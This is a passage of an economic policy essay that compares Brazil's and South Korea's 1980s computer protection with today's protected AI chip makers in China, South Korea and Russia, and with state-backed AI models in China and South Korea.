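South Korea's firms were also much bigger. Samsung Electronics had sales of $2.2 billion in 1986, almost four times those of Brazil's eight largest national computer firms combined, although most of its revenue came from consumer electronics. Korean companies invested roughly $250 million to $600 million a year in chip factories between 1984 and 1988. Hyundai survived the failure of a $300 million plant in the United States. In Brazil, neither the state nor private firms could find the roughly $100 million needed to start a chip industry properly.

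But firm size alone does not explain success. India's large business houses were slow to enter computing, and in one story that Evans repeats, a board took most of a year to approve a price cut and the company lost the market. Taiwan's industry relied more on smaller firms, yet it produced slightly more computers than South Korea in 1986, by Correa's figures. The size of the chaebol was also partly a result of earlier industrial policy, so it is not really a separate explanation from government policy.

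Multinationals had a much stronger position in Brazil than in South Korea. IBM and Burroughs had been in Brazil since before the Second World War and had factories, customers and political influence there. IBM came to South Korea only in 1967 and did not manufacture computers there, so the government could favour Korean firms without first restraining a powerful foreign manufacturer. This would help explain why SEI spent so much time on policing. But India did not develop a competitive hardware industry after IBM left, so removing the dominant foreign company was not enough to create one.

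Brazil's debt crisis is a less convincing explanation for its weak exports. The crisis left the government short of money for research and made private investment riskier. Yet Brazilian-owned informatics firms kept growing fast during most of the 1980s, and Mexico greatly increased its computer exports after its own debt crisis began in 1982. A crisis can encourage exports, because customers at home buy less and a weaker currency makes goods cheaper abroad.

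Access to the American market helped South Korea and Mexico. Daewoo sold about 200,000 PCs a year through Leading Edge, a small American distributor, and Mexican factories were close to their American customers. Brazil faced the threat of American sanctions from 1985, but it was already selling aircraft and shoes in the United States, and its protected computer makers had exported very little before the dispute began. The dispute may have hurt them more by making American technology harder to license, as it did with Unix.

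### What four countries can show

These four cases are not enough to tell the explanations apart. South Korea had large firms, foreign licences, imported parts, pressure to export and few entrenched multinationals all at once. Any one of these, or the combination, could have produced its success. Five yes-or-no features can combine in 32 ways, and four countries cover at most four of them.

Evans spent about ten years on his three-country study and interviewed officials and executives in each country. He concludes that state support helped to create all three industries, but concedes that disproving the alternative would take evidence from far more countries. *To Create an Industry* (2018), which compares consumer electronics in Mexico and Taiwan, argues that Evans does little to question his assumption that the state was the main force behind local development. That assumption is hard to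 test with his cases because the state intervened in all three countries.

*The effect of industrial policies on the electronic sector in Brazil* (Batista, 2010) compares Brazil's exports with those of a group of emerging economies and calls the result of Brazil's electronics policies a "total disaster". It estimates that Brazil's exports of manufactures could have been 36% to 46% higher with better policies, and that the accumulated loss since 1984 was 3.6 to 4.6 times the country's revenue from exported manufactures in 2005.

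The estimate depends on the assumption that Brazil would otherwise have performed like the comparison group. It also covers years well after the reserve ended, so it includes the effects of the tax relief and other policies that replaced it. Lost export revenue is also much larger than lost income. If Brazil had exported PC clones on the Korean pattern, with 10% of the value added at home, $1 billion of exports would have generated about $100 million in Brazilian wages, profits and taxes. Batista gives good reason to think that Brazil missed a large export industry, but not that it became poorer by anything like the amount he calculates.

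### Features to check in other industries

The comparison suggests five features to check in any protected industry, each easier to measure than technological autonomy or overall policy quality.

| Feature | What to check | Brazil | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exports | Share of national firms' output sold abroad, after subtracting imported parts | Very low; multinationals did most of the exporting | Almost 90% of microcomputers, but with little value added in clones |
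| Access to foreign technology | Whether firms can license current designs and learn from the people who made them | Time-limited licences; officials refused some, including MS-DOS in 1987 | Repeated licensing, with research offices in the United States |
| Scale of firms | Whether a firm can pay for the next generation of product | Largest national computer firm had sales of $112 million in 1986 | Samsung Electronics had sales of $2.2 billion in 1986 |
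| Cost of inputs | Price that firms pay for parts, compared with the world price | Two to five times the world price | Firms imported 60% of their parts in 1987 |
| Credible end date | Whether a law ends all of the protection, and whether firms expect it to hold | Eight years for import controls, no limit for the ownership rule | Gradual opening during the 1980s |

The first four features distinguish South Korea from Brazil fairly clearly. The case for an end date comes more from economic theory than from these countries' experience, since Correa attributes South Korea's opening to American and European demands. A deadline may also matter less to an exporter. A company that sells nine-tenths of its computers abroad already makes most of its sales without protection, so it loses little when the home market opens. Brazil's manufacturers sold nearly everything at home and had far more reason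 to ask for an extension.

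## Protected AI chip makers today

Huawei, the telecommunications company that is now China's leading designer of AI chips, also sells nearly all of its AI chips in China. Its customers have few legal alternatives because the US government limits what Nvidia, the American market leader, can sell in China, and the Chinese government steers buyers away from the chips Nvidia can still sell there. Chinese buyers of AI chips are therefore in a similar position to Brazilian buyers of minicomputers under the market reserve, although no Chinese law reserves the market for national firms. South Korea and Russia also support national chip designers, South Korea in an open market and Russia in a closed one.

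### What an AI accelerator needs

An AI accelerator is a chip designed for the calculations used in training and running AI models. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing power, its two main parts are the logic die, which does the arithmetic, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory chips beside the die that stores data and feeds it to the die. A fast logic die is of little use with slow memory because it sits idle until data arrives.

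To produce accelerators, a country needs a design, a factory that can print very small transistors, a supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and software that lets programmers use the chip. A government can easily keep out finished accelerators, because most go to a small number of large data centres. It can also tell those data centres which software to use, although their programmers then have to rewrite their code. But until its own firms make equivalents, it can't exclude foreign factory equipment or memory without stopping its own accelerator production.

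China designs its accelerators at home and depends on other countries mainly for manufacturing. SMIC, its leading contract chip maker, relies on an older generation of lithography machines, which print the circuits, because export controls block the newest ones. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, by Epoch AI's figures, while the Taiwanese company TSMC fits 224 million with the process it uses for Nvidia's latest chips. China's memory makers are about two generations behind in high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

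### The American closure and the Chinese one

The United States began the closure in October 2022, when it restricted sales to China of the most powerful accelerators and of equipment for making them. Nvidia designed weaker chips for the Chinese market, and the U.S. government later restricted several of those. In December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to the controls.

It has since relaxed them slightly. From February 2026 it allowed Nvidia to sell limited numbers of the H200, a powerful chip from an earlier generation, to some Chinese customers, according to Huxiu's *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (roughly, "Huawei doesn't have enough AI chips to sell", 2026). Nvidia did not sell all the chips it was allowed to. In the quarter that ended in July, these H200 sales brought in less than 1% of its $89 billion of data-centre revenue.

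In November 2026 Washington tightened the controls again to stop Chinese companies from getting round them by renting American chips in third countries. The new rule, announced in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), requires foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies to identify their end users. It also adds licensing requirements for chip sales to five countries with a high risk of diversion, including Brazil, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

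Beijing's own restrictions on foreign chips are harder to document because it imposes them largely through unpublished guidance. In September 2025, the press reported that China's internet regulator had told the country's largest technology companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had made for the Chinese market. Two months later, the press reported an order that new state-funded data centres use only Chinese AI chips. In August 2026, Nvidia told investors that it could hardly offer a competitive product that both the US and Chinese governments would approve for wide sale in China.

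Either government could therefore keep the market mostly closed even if the other wanted to open it. The unsold H200s suggest that Beijing's guidance has some effect, but American conditions on those sales may also have put buyers off.

### Huawei's output and performance

Epoch AI compares Nvidia's B300 with Huawei's current accelerator, the Ascend 950, whose 950DT version has the faster memory. A petaflop is a million billion calculations a second, measured here in a low-precision format common in running AI models. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip that first shipped in 2022.

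| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of one chip (950DT and B300) | 2 petaflops | 13.5 petaflops |
| Memory bandwidth of one chip | 4 terabytes a second | 8 terabytes a second |
| Approximate price of one chip | $20,000 (assumed) | $40,000 |
| Accelerators of all models, 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Total computing power, 2026 | 0.88 million H100-equivalents | 23 million H100-equivalents |

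Huawei is estimated to make about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, with less than 4% as much theoretical computing power in total. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that an H100-equivalent is only a ratio of peak speeds. Weak software or slow connections between chips can leave much of that speed unused, and Epoch AI expects this to widen the gap between Huawei and Nvidia in practice.

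A dollar spent on Nvidia's B300 buys about 3.4 times as much arithmetic as a dollar spent on Huawei's 950DT, but about the same memory bandwidth. Bandwidth often limits how fast a model writes its answer, so Huawei's chip may be reasonable value for that work. The comparison depends heavily on the assumed price. Huxiu reports that the 950PR, a version with cheaper and slower memory, sold for more than 80,000 yuan (about $12,000) in the autumn of 2026. At that price, its arithmetic costs about twice as much as Nvidia's and its bandwidth about one and a half times as much.

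Epoch AI expects Huawei to remain three to four years behind Nvidia until at least 2030. The first Huawei Ascend chip likely to come close to Nvidia's B200, from late 2024, is due in late 2028. Nvidia's speed lead over Huawei, nearly sevenfold with the B300, is likely to grow to about 17.5-fold in 2027, when Nvidia's next chips arrive. The lag in years can stay the same while the speed gap widens if the best chips are improving faster than before. A four-year lag produces a sevenfold gap when the best chips improve about 1.6-fold a year, and a 17.5-fold gap when they roughly double every year.

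By one measure, Huawei's newer Ascend chip is slower than its predecessor. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) counts the older Ascend 910C as 0.76 of an H100. The newer 950DT has only about half of an H100's speed. Epoch AI reports that many of the 910C's large logic dies came from TSMC, while the 950 depends much more on SMIC. Larger dies are more likely to contain a defect, so Huawei probably made the new ones smaller to get more working chips from each wafer. The 950 partly makes up for the lost speed by supporting low-precision arithmetic, which newer models can use. Still, a manufacturer that moves production to its home country may have to accept a weaker product for several years, even when its designers are improving.

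### Energy and the Horinger site

Huawei makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 accelerators, while Nvidia's comparable system links 72. According to the technology site Tom's Hardware, Huawei's system produces more computing power than Nvidia's but draws 559 kilowatts, compared with 145 for Nvidia's. Huawei's system therefore uses about 2.3 times as much electricity for the same amount of computing.

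That waste costs little compared with the price of the chips. To match Nvidia's system, Huawei's chips would need about 190 extra kilowatts. At an illustrative price of six cents per kilowatt-hour, the extra electricity would cost about $100,000 a year, while 72 Nvidia chips cost nearly $3 million. Finding enough power is the harder problem, but China has plenty. Since 2011, it has added generating capacity equal to that of the entire US grid, according to the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. *In the AI race with the US* (Yew and Wen, 2026) also identifies electricity as a possible way for China to narrow the gap.

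Electricity can't make up for a shortage of chips, however. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is probably one of the largest in China, but Cottier and Bye of Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that it has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world.

They counted and measured the rooftop cooling units in satellite photographs to work out how much power the computers inside could use. Four buildings had enough cooling for 286 megawatts of AI computers, and three seemed to be running. They then estimated which chips filled those buildings from Huawei's sales in the months before each one opened, which gave about 105,000 of the 910C and 8,000 of an older model. The total is 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. If their figure for Colossus 2 is right, Horinger's share could be from 3% to 12%.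 Nobody outside Huawei has counted the chips, and the estimate would be too high if some racks were empty.

### Software and live traffic

Nvidia's other advantage is CUDA, the software that most AI programmers use to run code on its chips. Huawei's equivalent is CANN. When the Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips. An earlier Epoch AI analysis describes the software around Chinese chips as unstable, badly documented and prone to bugs.

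DeepSeek has since had more success running finished models, which is easier than training them. In December 2026 it said that Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for one of its models, and it published the code it uses to run models on them. Over a two-hour period, the median user waited 277 milliseconds for an answer to begin, and the model then produced about 138 tokens (pieces of words) per second, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026).

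These are good speeds for a commercial service, so Ascend chips work for this purpose. But most of the input had already been processed and stored, which shortens the wait. DeepSeek did not reveal what share of its traffic ran on Ascend, and its published code also supports Nvidia's chips.

Experts disagree about how mature the software is. Epoch AI puts CANN years behind CUDA, while Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, call Huawei's software "already mature and well developed". Their evidence is more direct, because they tested an Ascend 950PR and examined DeepSeek's new code, but it mostly concerns one exceptionally skilled customer. A company without engineers who can write low-level chip code might find the same software much less mature.

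### Market share, smuggling and exports

Huawei's rotating chairman, Xu Zhijun, said in the autumn of 2026 that, based on the data Huawei could collect, Ascend had probably overtaken Nvidia in China. He gave no percentages. ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) had already described Chinese companies overtaking Nvidia at home in June.

The claim is credible for new, legal sales. If Huawei sells 1.5 million chips in 2026 at an average of $12,000, it earns about $4.5 billion a quarter, compared with less than $0.9 billion for Nvidia's licensed H200s. But these sales exclude much of the computing power that Chinese companies use. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* ("China Bypasses US Sanctions Through the Cloud," 2026) estimates that Chinese companies will rent about one million H100-equivalents of foreign computing power in 2026, more than Huawei's output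 for the year. The same forecast, made before the new American rule, had the rented total reaching 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

Other chips enter China illegally. The Singapore company Megaspeed is under investigation on suspicion of diverting Nvidia chips there, and in November 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after scrutiny of his ties to Megaspeed's former head. As in Brazil, smuggling lets some users get better machines than the national industry can make. Unlike in Brazil, smugglers also supply the protected manufacturer. Epoch AI estimates that 430,000 of Huawei's chips in 2026 use foreign HBM that was stockpiled before the December 2024 controls or smuggled in 2025, and that another 80,000 use more recently smuggled HBM. These two groups make up about a third of Huawei's chips and provide two-fifths of its computing power. Only 240,000 chips use Chinese HBM,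 and the rest, all 950PRs, use no HBM.

Exports are very small. In June 2026, Huawei was considering sending Ascend chips to Latin America (Patrick 2026, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*). By September, it had put off a global launch because it could not meet demand at home (Shilov 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*).

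Instead, it has begun to rent foreigners chips that stay in its own data centres. TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026) dates the service's launch to 30 November. A few weeks earlier, Huawei and several partners opened a one-billion-yuan ($150 million) cluster in southern China for foreign customers, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026). Even if the whole budget had been spent on chips at $20,000 each, it would have bought only 7,500, or 0.5% of Huawei's output for the year. Foreign customers have therefore not yet tested Ascend at any significant scale.

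### Do export controls protect Chinese chip makers?

American export controls are meant to hold back Chinese AI. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that they restrict chips only as a means of limiting advanced AI systems, which need enormous computing power. But by keeping Nvidia out of China, the controls also shelter Chinese chip makers from competition, as CAPRE tried to do for Brazilian computer makers. SemiAnalysis, in an article on Huawei's production, finds this ironic because China itself pushed out Google in the 2010s, partly to foster its own industry.

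Nvidia, which has an obvious interest in this argument, warned its investors in August 2026 that its absence from China was helping competitors win customers and software developers. Huxiu adds that buyers need to plan years ahead. A company cannot design a data centre around a chip that either government might block next year, so it has reason to pay for the move to Ascend even if Nvidia's chip is better. Every customer that moves also reports faults in Huawei's software, which Huawei can then fix. Epoch AI thinks this cycle could become important but is still in its early stages.

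Supporters of the controls reply that Chinese AI companies would gain far more than Chinese chip makers would lose. According to an analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations, three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. This is plausible, since an H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, and three million of them would equal more than three years of Huawei's current output. On Epoch AI's figures for 2026, Huawei would reach half of Nvidia's output if it made thirteen times as many chips, so the analysis's claim that even a hundred times as many would fall short looks exaggerated.

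The American controls shelter Huawei, but they also deny it the foreign machines and memory it needs to grow. A company protected by a tariff or a market reserve can still buy the best machines in the world. Epoch AI estimates that without foreign HBM, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

For now, protection probably adds little to Huawei's sales. *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026) reports that the company's older 910C had sold out by August 2026, although it could not fully replace the H200. Xu has urged suppliers to work faster and produce more. If Nvidia returned, a firm that already sells every chip it can make would sell fewer only if Nvidia sold enough to end the shortage, but it would have to charge less. Intended prices for the 950DT rose by 20% to 50% within two months in 2026, mainly because memory cost more, but customers with a free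 choice of chips might have refused to pay.

The protection matters more for software. Chinese programmers would probably have put little work into Ascend if they could have bought all the Nvidia chips they wanted, and their work will still be useful when Huawei can make more chips. The controls on finished chips therefore help Huawei's software, while the controls on equipment and memory limit its production. So far the limits on production seem to matter much more, because Huawei's most urgent problem is supply. That could change if Chinese memory makers expand as planned. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable memory in 2026 as Huawei gets from Chinese suppliers, and 11 times as much in 2028.

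### South Korea's open market

South Korea subsidises AI chip designers without closing its market to Nvidia. The best known, Rebellions and FuriosaAI, design accelerators for running models rather than training them. TSMC makes FuriosaAI's chip, and Samsung makes Rebellions' chips. Both designers can buy high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from the Korean companies that lead the world in making it. The government finances research, buys domestic accelerators for trial projects and has created a fund of 150 trillion won (roughly $100 billion) for strategic industries, including AI and chips.

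In July 2025 the electronics group LG chose FuriosaAI's chip to run its AI models after testing it for seven months. This is stronger evidence of the chip's quality than the same order would be in China, because LG could have bought Nvidia's chips instead. In September the chip maker Rebellions raised $250 million at a valuation of $1.4 billion.

The open market makes it harder for these firms to win sales, since their own government buys from Nvidia. In October 2025 Nvidia announced that it would supply more than 260,000 accelerators to South Korea's government and largest companies. Epoch AI counts each chip as about 2.5 H100-equivalents, so the total is about 650,000 H100-equivalents, or nearly three-quarters of what Huawei will produce in 2026. Korean users get the computing power they want, and Korean chip designers compete for the remaining demand. If the designers fail, the loss will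 be mostly public and investors' money rather than years of weaker computers for everyone else.

### Russia's closed market

Russia has favoured domestic processors in state purchases for years, and it requires operators of critical infrastructure to switch to approved domestic equipment by 2030. Its two main designs, Elbrus and Baikal, are general-purpose processors rather than AI accelerators, so the comparison is more about protection than AI.

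Even before the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Russian-designed processors had trouble finding customers. Sberbank, the largest Russian bank, is state-controlled and had political reasons to judge them favorably. But in December 2021 its engineers reported that servers with an Elbrus processor had failed the bank's tests because they had too little memory, too few cores and too low a clock speed.

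Foreign restrictions did much more damage. TSMC, which had manufactured both designs, stopped serving Russian customers after the invasion. British sanctions also cut Baikal's designers off from the technology of Arm, the British company whose processor architecture they used. Russian factories could not take over production because they print transistors many times larger. In March 2025, officials announced the country's first home-built lithography machine of the modern era, which can make chips at 350 nanometres, a level leading manufacturers reached in the mid-1990s.

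Russia designed its Baikal and Elbrus processors at home, as the Brazilian engineers had advised, but it lost its supply within weeks because they were made in Taiwan. The closed market guaranteed customers for the processors, but it didn't ensure that anyone would make them.

### The five features compared

The same features that separated Brazil from South Korea in the 1980s can be checked for these three industries.

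| Feature | China (Huawei) | South Korea (Rebellions, FuriosaAI) | Russia (Elbrus, Baikal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exports | Well under 1% of output in the known cluster for foreigners, plus a new cloud service | Few so far, but no home market to hide in | Negligible |
| Access to foreign technology | Legal access mostly blocked; stockpiled and smuggled parts | Open | Mostly blocked since 2022 |
| Scale of firms | 1.5 million accelerators in 2026 | Start-ups worth one or two billion dollars | Small design companies |
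| Cost of inputs | Scarce memory, rising prices | World prices, with leading memory makers nearby | No home factory for advanced chips |
| Credible end date | None; Washington controls part of the closure | No closure to end; subsidies depend on the budget | None; the 2030 deadline is for buyers |

China does well only on scale, South Korea does well on technology and inputs, and Russia does well on none of the criteria. The end date of protection is an unusual problem for China. Infant-industry theory assumes that one government both grants protection and withdraws it, but Beijing cannot promise Huawei that the American controls will last, or threaten to lift them if Huawei fails to improve. This uncertainty may discourage investment, as Silvia Helena feared in Brazil. So far, China's government has probably reassured investors by showing that it would discourage purchases from Nvidia even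 if the controls were lifted.

### Where China resembles Brazil

Huawei's chips trail Nvidia's by three to four years, similar to Brazil's lag of three to five years, though the Brazilian figure accounts for price and Huawei's does not. Nvidia's chips provide 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar as Huawei's, which is close to the gap of three to five times that the regressions imply for Brazil in 1988. There may be no gap in memory bandwidth per dollar.

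Inputs are expensive in both cases, but for different reasons. Brazil made parts expensive by protecting its own component makers, and could have fixed this by allowing imports. Huawei lacks high-bandwidth memory (HBM) because a foreign government forbids its sale, so Beijing can fix the shortage only by helping Chinese manufacturers catch up, which takes years. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, HBM production grows eighteenfold from the end of 2026 to the end of 2030. That would give Huawei 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, still less than Nvidia's output in 2026.

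Software also holds both industries back. Huawei has the same disadvantage with CUDA that Cobra had with Unix, but DeepSeek has found a way around it that takes less effort than Cobra's six-year rewrite. DeepSeek's new libraries let programmers use the same commands for Nvidia and Ascend chips, so a company can move to Ascend gradually and keep its existing code.

### Where China differs

The biggest difference is the size of the market. Brazil's first four minicomputer makers were to share an expected market of about 400 machines a year. Huawei alone expects to make 1.5 million accelerators in 2026, about as many as it had sold in all earlier years combined. That would roughly double its cumulative output, and if its costs follow the average pattern for memory makers, each doubling cuts them by 20%. No Brazilian firm could have reduced its costs that quickly, but the reduction is still too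 small to keep up with Nvidia, whose chips may become more than twice as powerful in the same year.

Huawei also has far more engineers and money than Brazil's computer firms had. It spent about 180 billion yuan ($25 billion) on research in 2024 and had 113,000 research employees, according to its annual report. Brazil's national computer firms had fewer than 1,400 research graduates between them in 1983. The Chinese government set up its third chip investment fund in 2024, with 344 billion yuan, whereas little of the research money promised in Brazil's 1984 law arrived.

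Chinese firms compete with each other more than a look at Huawei alone would suggest. Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba are all increasing production of their own accelerators, and large customers such as ByteDance buy from several suppliers. Brazil had many microcomputer makers too, but they were too small to pay for a new generation of machines. Alibaba and Baidu can fund new designs with revenue from their other businesses and use the chips in their own data centres. They also compete with Huawei for scarce high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's share of this memory from China's largest memory maker will fall from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028. Rivalry may therefore improve Chinese designs while shortening every firm's production runs.

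China has therefore avoided the small scale and underfunding that weakened Brazil's computer makers. But it has less access to foreign technology than they had, since they could license foreign designs and buy the latest processors. Goldberg and colleagues found that chip industries outside the United States depend on foreign technology to get started. Huawei will be the first exception if it catches up without legal access to the best factories or memory.

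### Is it worth making every layer at home?

Luca Belli, who teaches law in Rio de Janeiro, argues that most countries should not try to produce every layer of AI at home. In his Carnegie Endowment essay *Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness* (2026), he writes that doing so conflicts with how the industry works, because the supply chain consists of extremely specialised firms, each layer needs enormous investment, and large networks of users favour the companies that already lead. He calls self-sufficiency "a logistical impossibility for most countries".

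Belli would judge a policy by whether it leaves a country able to make its own choices, such as changing suppliers or setting conditions on them. For hardware, he recommends that a country secure a strategic position in the global supply chain. South Korea's memory industry has such a position, because Nvidia needs its products as much as Korean companies need Nvidia's. Belli also wants common technical standards, so that users can change suppliers cheaply, and wants countries to share computing centres and buy together.

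The security case for paying more for domestic chips is that foreign supplies can be cut off, as they were for Russia and China. Belli takes this danger seriously but thinks that having diverse suppliers is a better defence than self-sufficiency. Diversifying works less well for accelerators than for most goods, because one American company dominates the market, its closest rivals are also American, and nearly all of them depend on TSMC. A country that the US government wants to exclude would gain little by dividing its orders among them.

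One can treat a national chip industry as insurance. It is worth its cost if

p · f · L > C

where C is the extra cost each year of supporting the industry, p is the chance of a cut-off in a given year, L is the damage that a cut-off would do to a country with no chip industry of its own, and f is the share of that damage that the industry would prevent. Suppose, with invented figures, that C is $10 billion and L is $100 billion. If the industry could replace every missing import, the insurance would be worth buying when the chance of a cut-off exceeds 10% a year. If it could replace only a quarter, because it also needs foreign machines and memory, the chance would have to exceed 40%.

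China has already been cut off, so its p is close to 1 and even a weak industry may be worth a high price. For most other countries, p is much lower. They would also struggle to raise f, because a crisis that stopped chip imports could also stop production of a national accelerator that depends on TSMC and Korean memory. Russia funded Elbrus and Baikal for years, but f was close to zero when the crisis came.

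## State-backed AI models today

Russia's chip designers lost their supply when a factory abroad stopped serving them. An AI model is harder to cut off, because a trained model is a file of numbers, called parameters, that anyone with a copy and enough chips can run. For the same reason, a government has more trouble keeping out foreign models than Brazil had keeping out foreign computers. China, South Korea, India and France all support national model makers, but the leading American services are available in all of them except China.

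### Why a model is harder to reserve than a computer

CAPRE could close the computer market by refusing import licences, but an AI model can enter a country over the internet without passing through customs. Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026 by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 3 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the file would take up three terabytes. Making another copy costs almost nothing, and a one-gigabit connection could download it in about seven hours.

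Most users never need the model file. They type a question, and a data centre abroad runs the model and returns an answer within seconds. Someone who wants a blocked chatbot can use a virtual private network, which hides the user's country, instead of relying on a smuggler.

Developers can also build on each other's open-weight models, because the owners publish the parameters. A company can train such a model further on, say, Hindi text or legal documents, at a small fraction of the original cost. The owner usually gives permission in advance, whereas Unitron had to reverse-engineer the Macintosh and still could not sell its copy.

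Running a model is expensive, however. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled an earlier model, Kimi K3, in July 2026, because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. A government that wants to control which models people use can inspect data centres more easily than downloads.

These differences weaken the infant-industry argument in one respect. Irwin and Klenow found that foreign chip makers learned from a country's output as easily as its own firms did. A state-funded open-weight model benefits foreigners even more, because they get the finished product on the day of release. The country that paid for it keeps its engineers' experience, but other countries can use the model for free.

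### What a model reserve would mean

A government could try to reserve its market for models with any of three rules.

| Rule | What the government does | What a private bank could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on foreign services | Blocks foreign chatbots and the connections that let software use foreign models | Download a foreign open-weight model and run it on its own computers |
| Licence rule | Requires approval for each model offered to the public | Use an unapproved model internally, or offer an approved one built on foreign weights |
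| Procurement rule | Buys only national models for ministries and state companies | Use any model it likes |

None of these is as strict as Brazil's market reserve. The closest equivalent would be a ban on foreign services combined with a licence that only nationally owned developers could get, and only for models they had trained from scratch. Officials would then have to detect supposedly national models that were foreign ones with a little extra training. SEI had the same difficulty judging whether a Brazilian computer was original, and a model's origin can be harder to see than a circuit board's.

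### China

China's chatbot market, much like its AI chip market, is closed from both the Chinese and American sides. Rules in force since August 2023 require companies offering generative AI to the public to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator. By the end of March 2025 the regulator had registered 346 services, and the leading American chatbots were not among them. OpenAI does not offer its services in China and has blocked software connections from there since July 2024. Since September 2025, Anthropic has refused to serve majority Chinese-owned companies, wherever they are based. The Chinese rules do not cover models companies use only internally, so they close less of the market than Brazil's reserve did.

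China's closed market had 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, according to CNNIC, the official body that collects the country's internet statistics. Public support for model makers is mostly indirect. In July 2025, for example, Shanghai's government offered 1 billion yuan ($140 million) in vouchers, including 600 million yuan for renting computing power. Private investors and large technology companies pay for most of the models.

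Chinese firms nevertheless compete hard with each other. On its release, Kimi K3.1 Pro overtook recent models from Xiaomi and DeepSeek on an index from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. A fourth Chinese developer, Z.ai, had the best open-weight model for cybersecurity that month. The newsletter Interconnects calls the open frontier "brutally competitive", with far more developers than the four substantial providers of closed models.

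They also compete abroad, which Brazil's protected computer makers hardly did. Moonshot charges $2 per million tokens sent to Kimi K3.1 Pro and $10 per million tokens the model produces. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, notes that this matches the price of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and is half that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. On Artificial Analysis's index, Kimi scored 55, against 58 for Opus 5.5 and 53 for three other leading American models. Programmers outside China can choose any of these models, so Moonshot has to compete for their business.

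Giving the weights away helps Moonshot reach those customers. Krywko argues that an open release lets other companies run the model on their own computers, which spreads it further than Moonshot's limited supply of chips would allow. American export controls may therefore have encouraged Chinese firms to publish their models.

### South Korea's contest

South Korea leaves its market open and pays companies to compete for the title of national model. The science ministry began the contest in June 2025 with five teams and the goal of reaching at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). It eliminates teams after each round. In theory, this is a good design because it sets a clear benchmark and drops the losers, as Juhász and colleagues recommend.

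In practice the ministry struggled to decide what to reward. In January 2026 it eliminated the internet company Naver, whose model reused part of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen, and the games company NC's AI subsidiary. It then admitted a start-up, Motif Technologies. In August Motif's model scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's index, ranking tenth in the world and first outside the United States and China. The ministry eliminated Motif anyway and kept three teams with lower scores: Upstage (37), SK Telecom (35) and LG AI Research (31) (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*; Lee, 2026, *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*).

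The scoring system explains part of this result. Benchmarks counted for 40 points out of 100, expert opinion for 35 and users' ratings for 25. The international index accounted for 25 of the 40 benchmark points, and each model seems to have received about a quarter of its index score, so Motif's 16-point lead over LG shrank to about four points. Even a model that matched the best American score of 63 would have earned fewer than 16 of the 25 points. LG had the lowest index score but came first with both the ten outside experts and the 185 members of the public, according to 서 (2026), in *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위* ("Detailed second-round scores released").

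The ministry said Motif's model was less usable than the others. Usability is reasonable to measure, since a national model achieves little if nobody wants to use it. But a jury's opinion is a weak substitute for customers' choices, and Motif asked whether the users had known whose model they were rating. Knowing that one answer came from LG and another from an obscure start-up could have influenced them.

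Ordinary Koreans have mostly chosen foreign services. In October 2026, about 91% of South Korea's AI-app users used ChatGPT, which had 18.76 million monthly users there. Anthropic's Claude had 2.1 million users, fifteen times as many as a year earlier. iNews24's *AI 선도국 따라잡을 마지막 골든타임* (2026) ("The last golden hour to catch up with the AI leaders") gives these figures, along with the best index scores for the United States (63), China (60) and South Korea (47). If all three scores come from the same version of the index, South Korea has reached 75% of the U.S. score and China just over 95%, which is the target South Korea set for itself.

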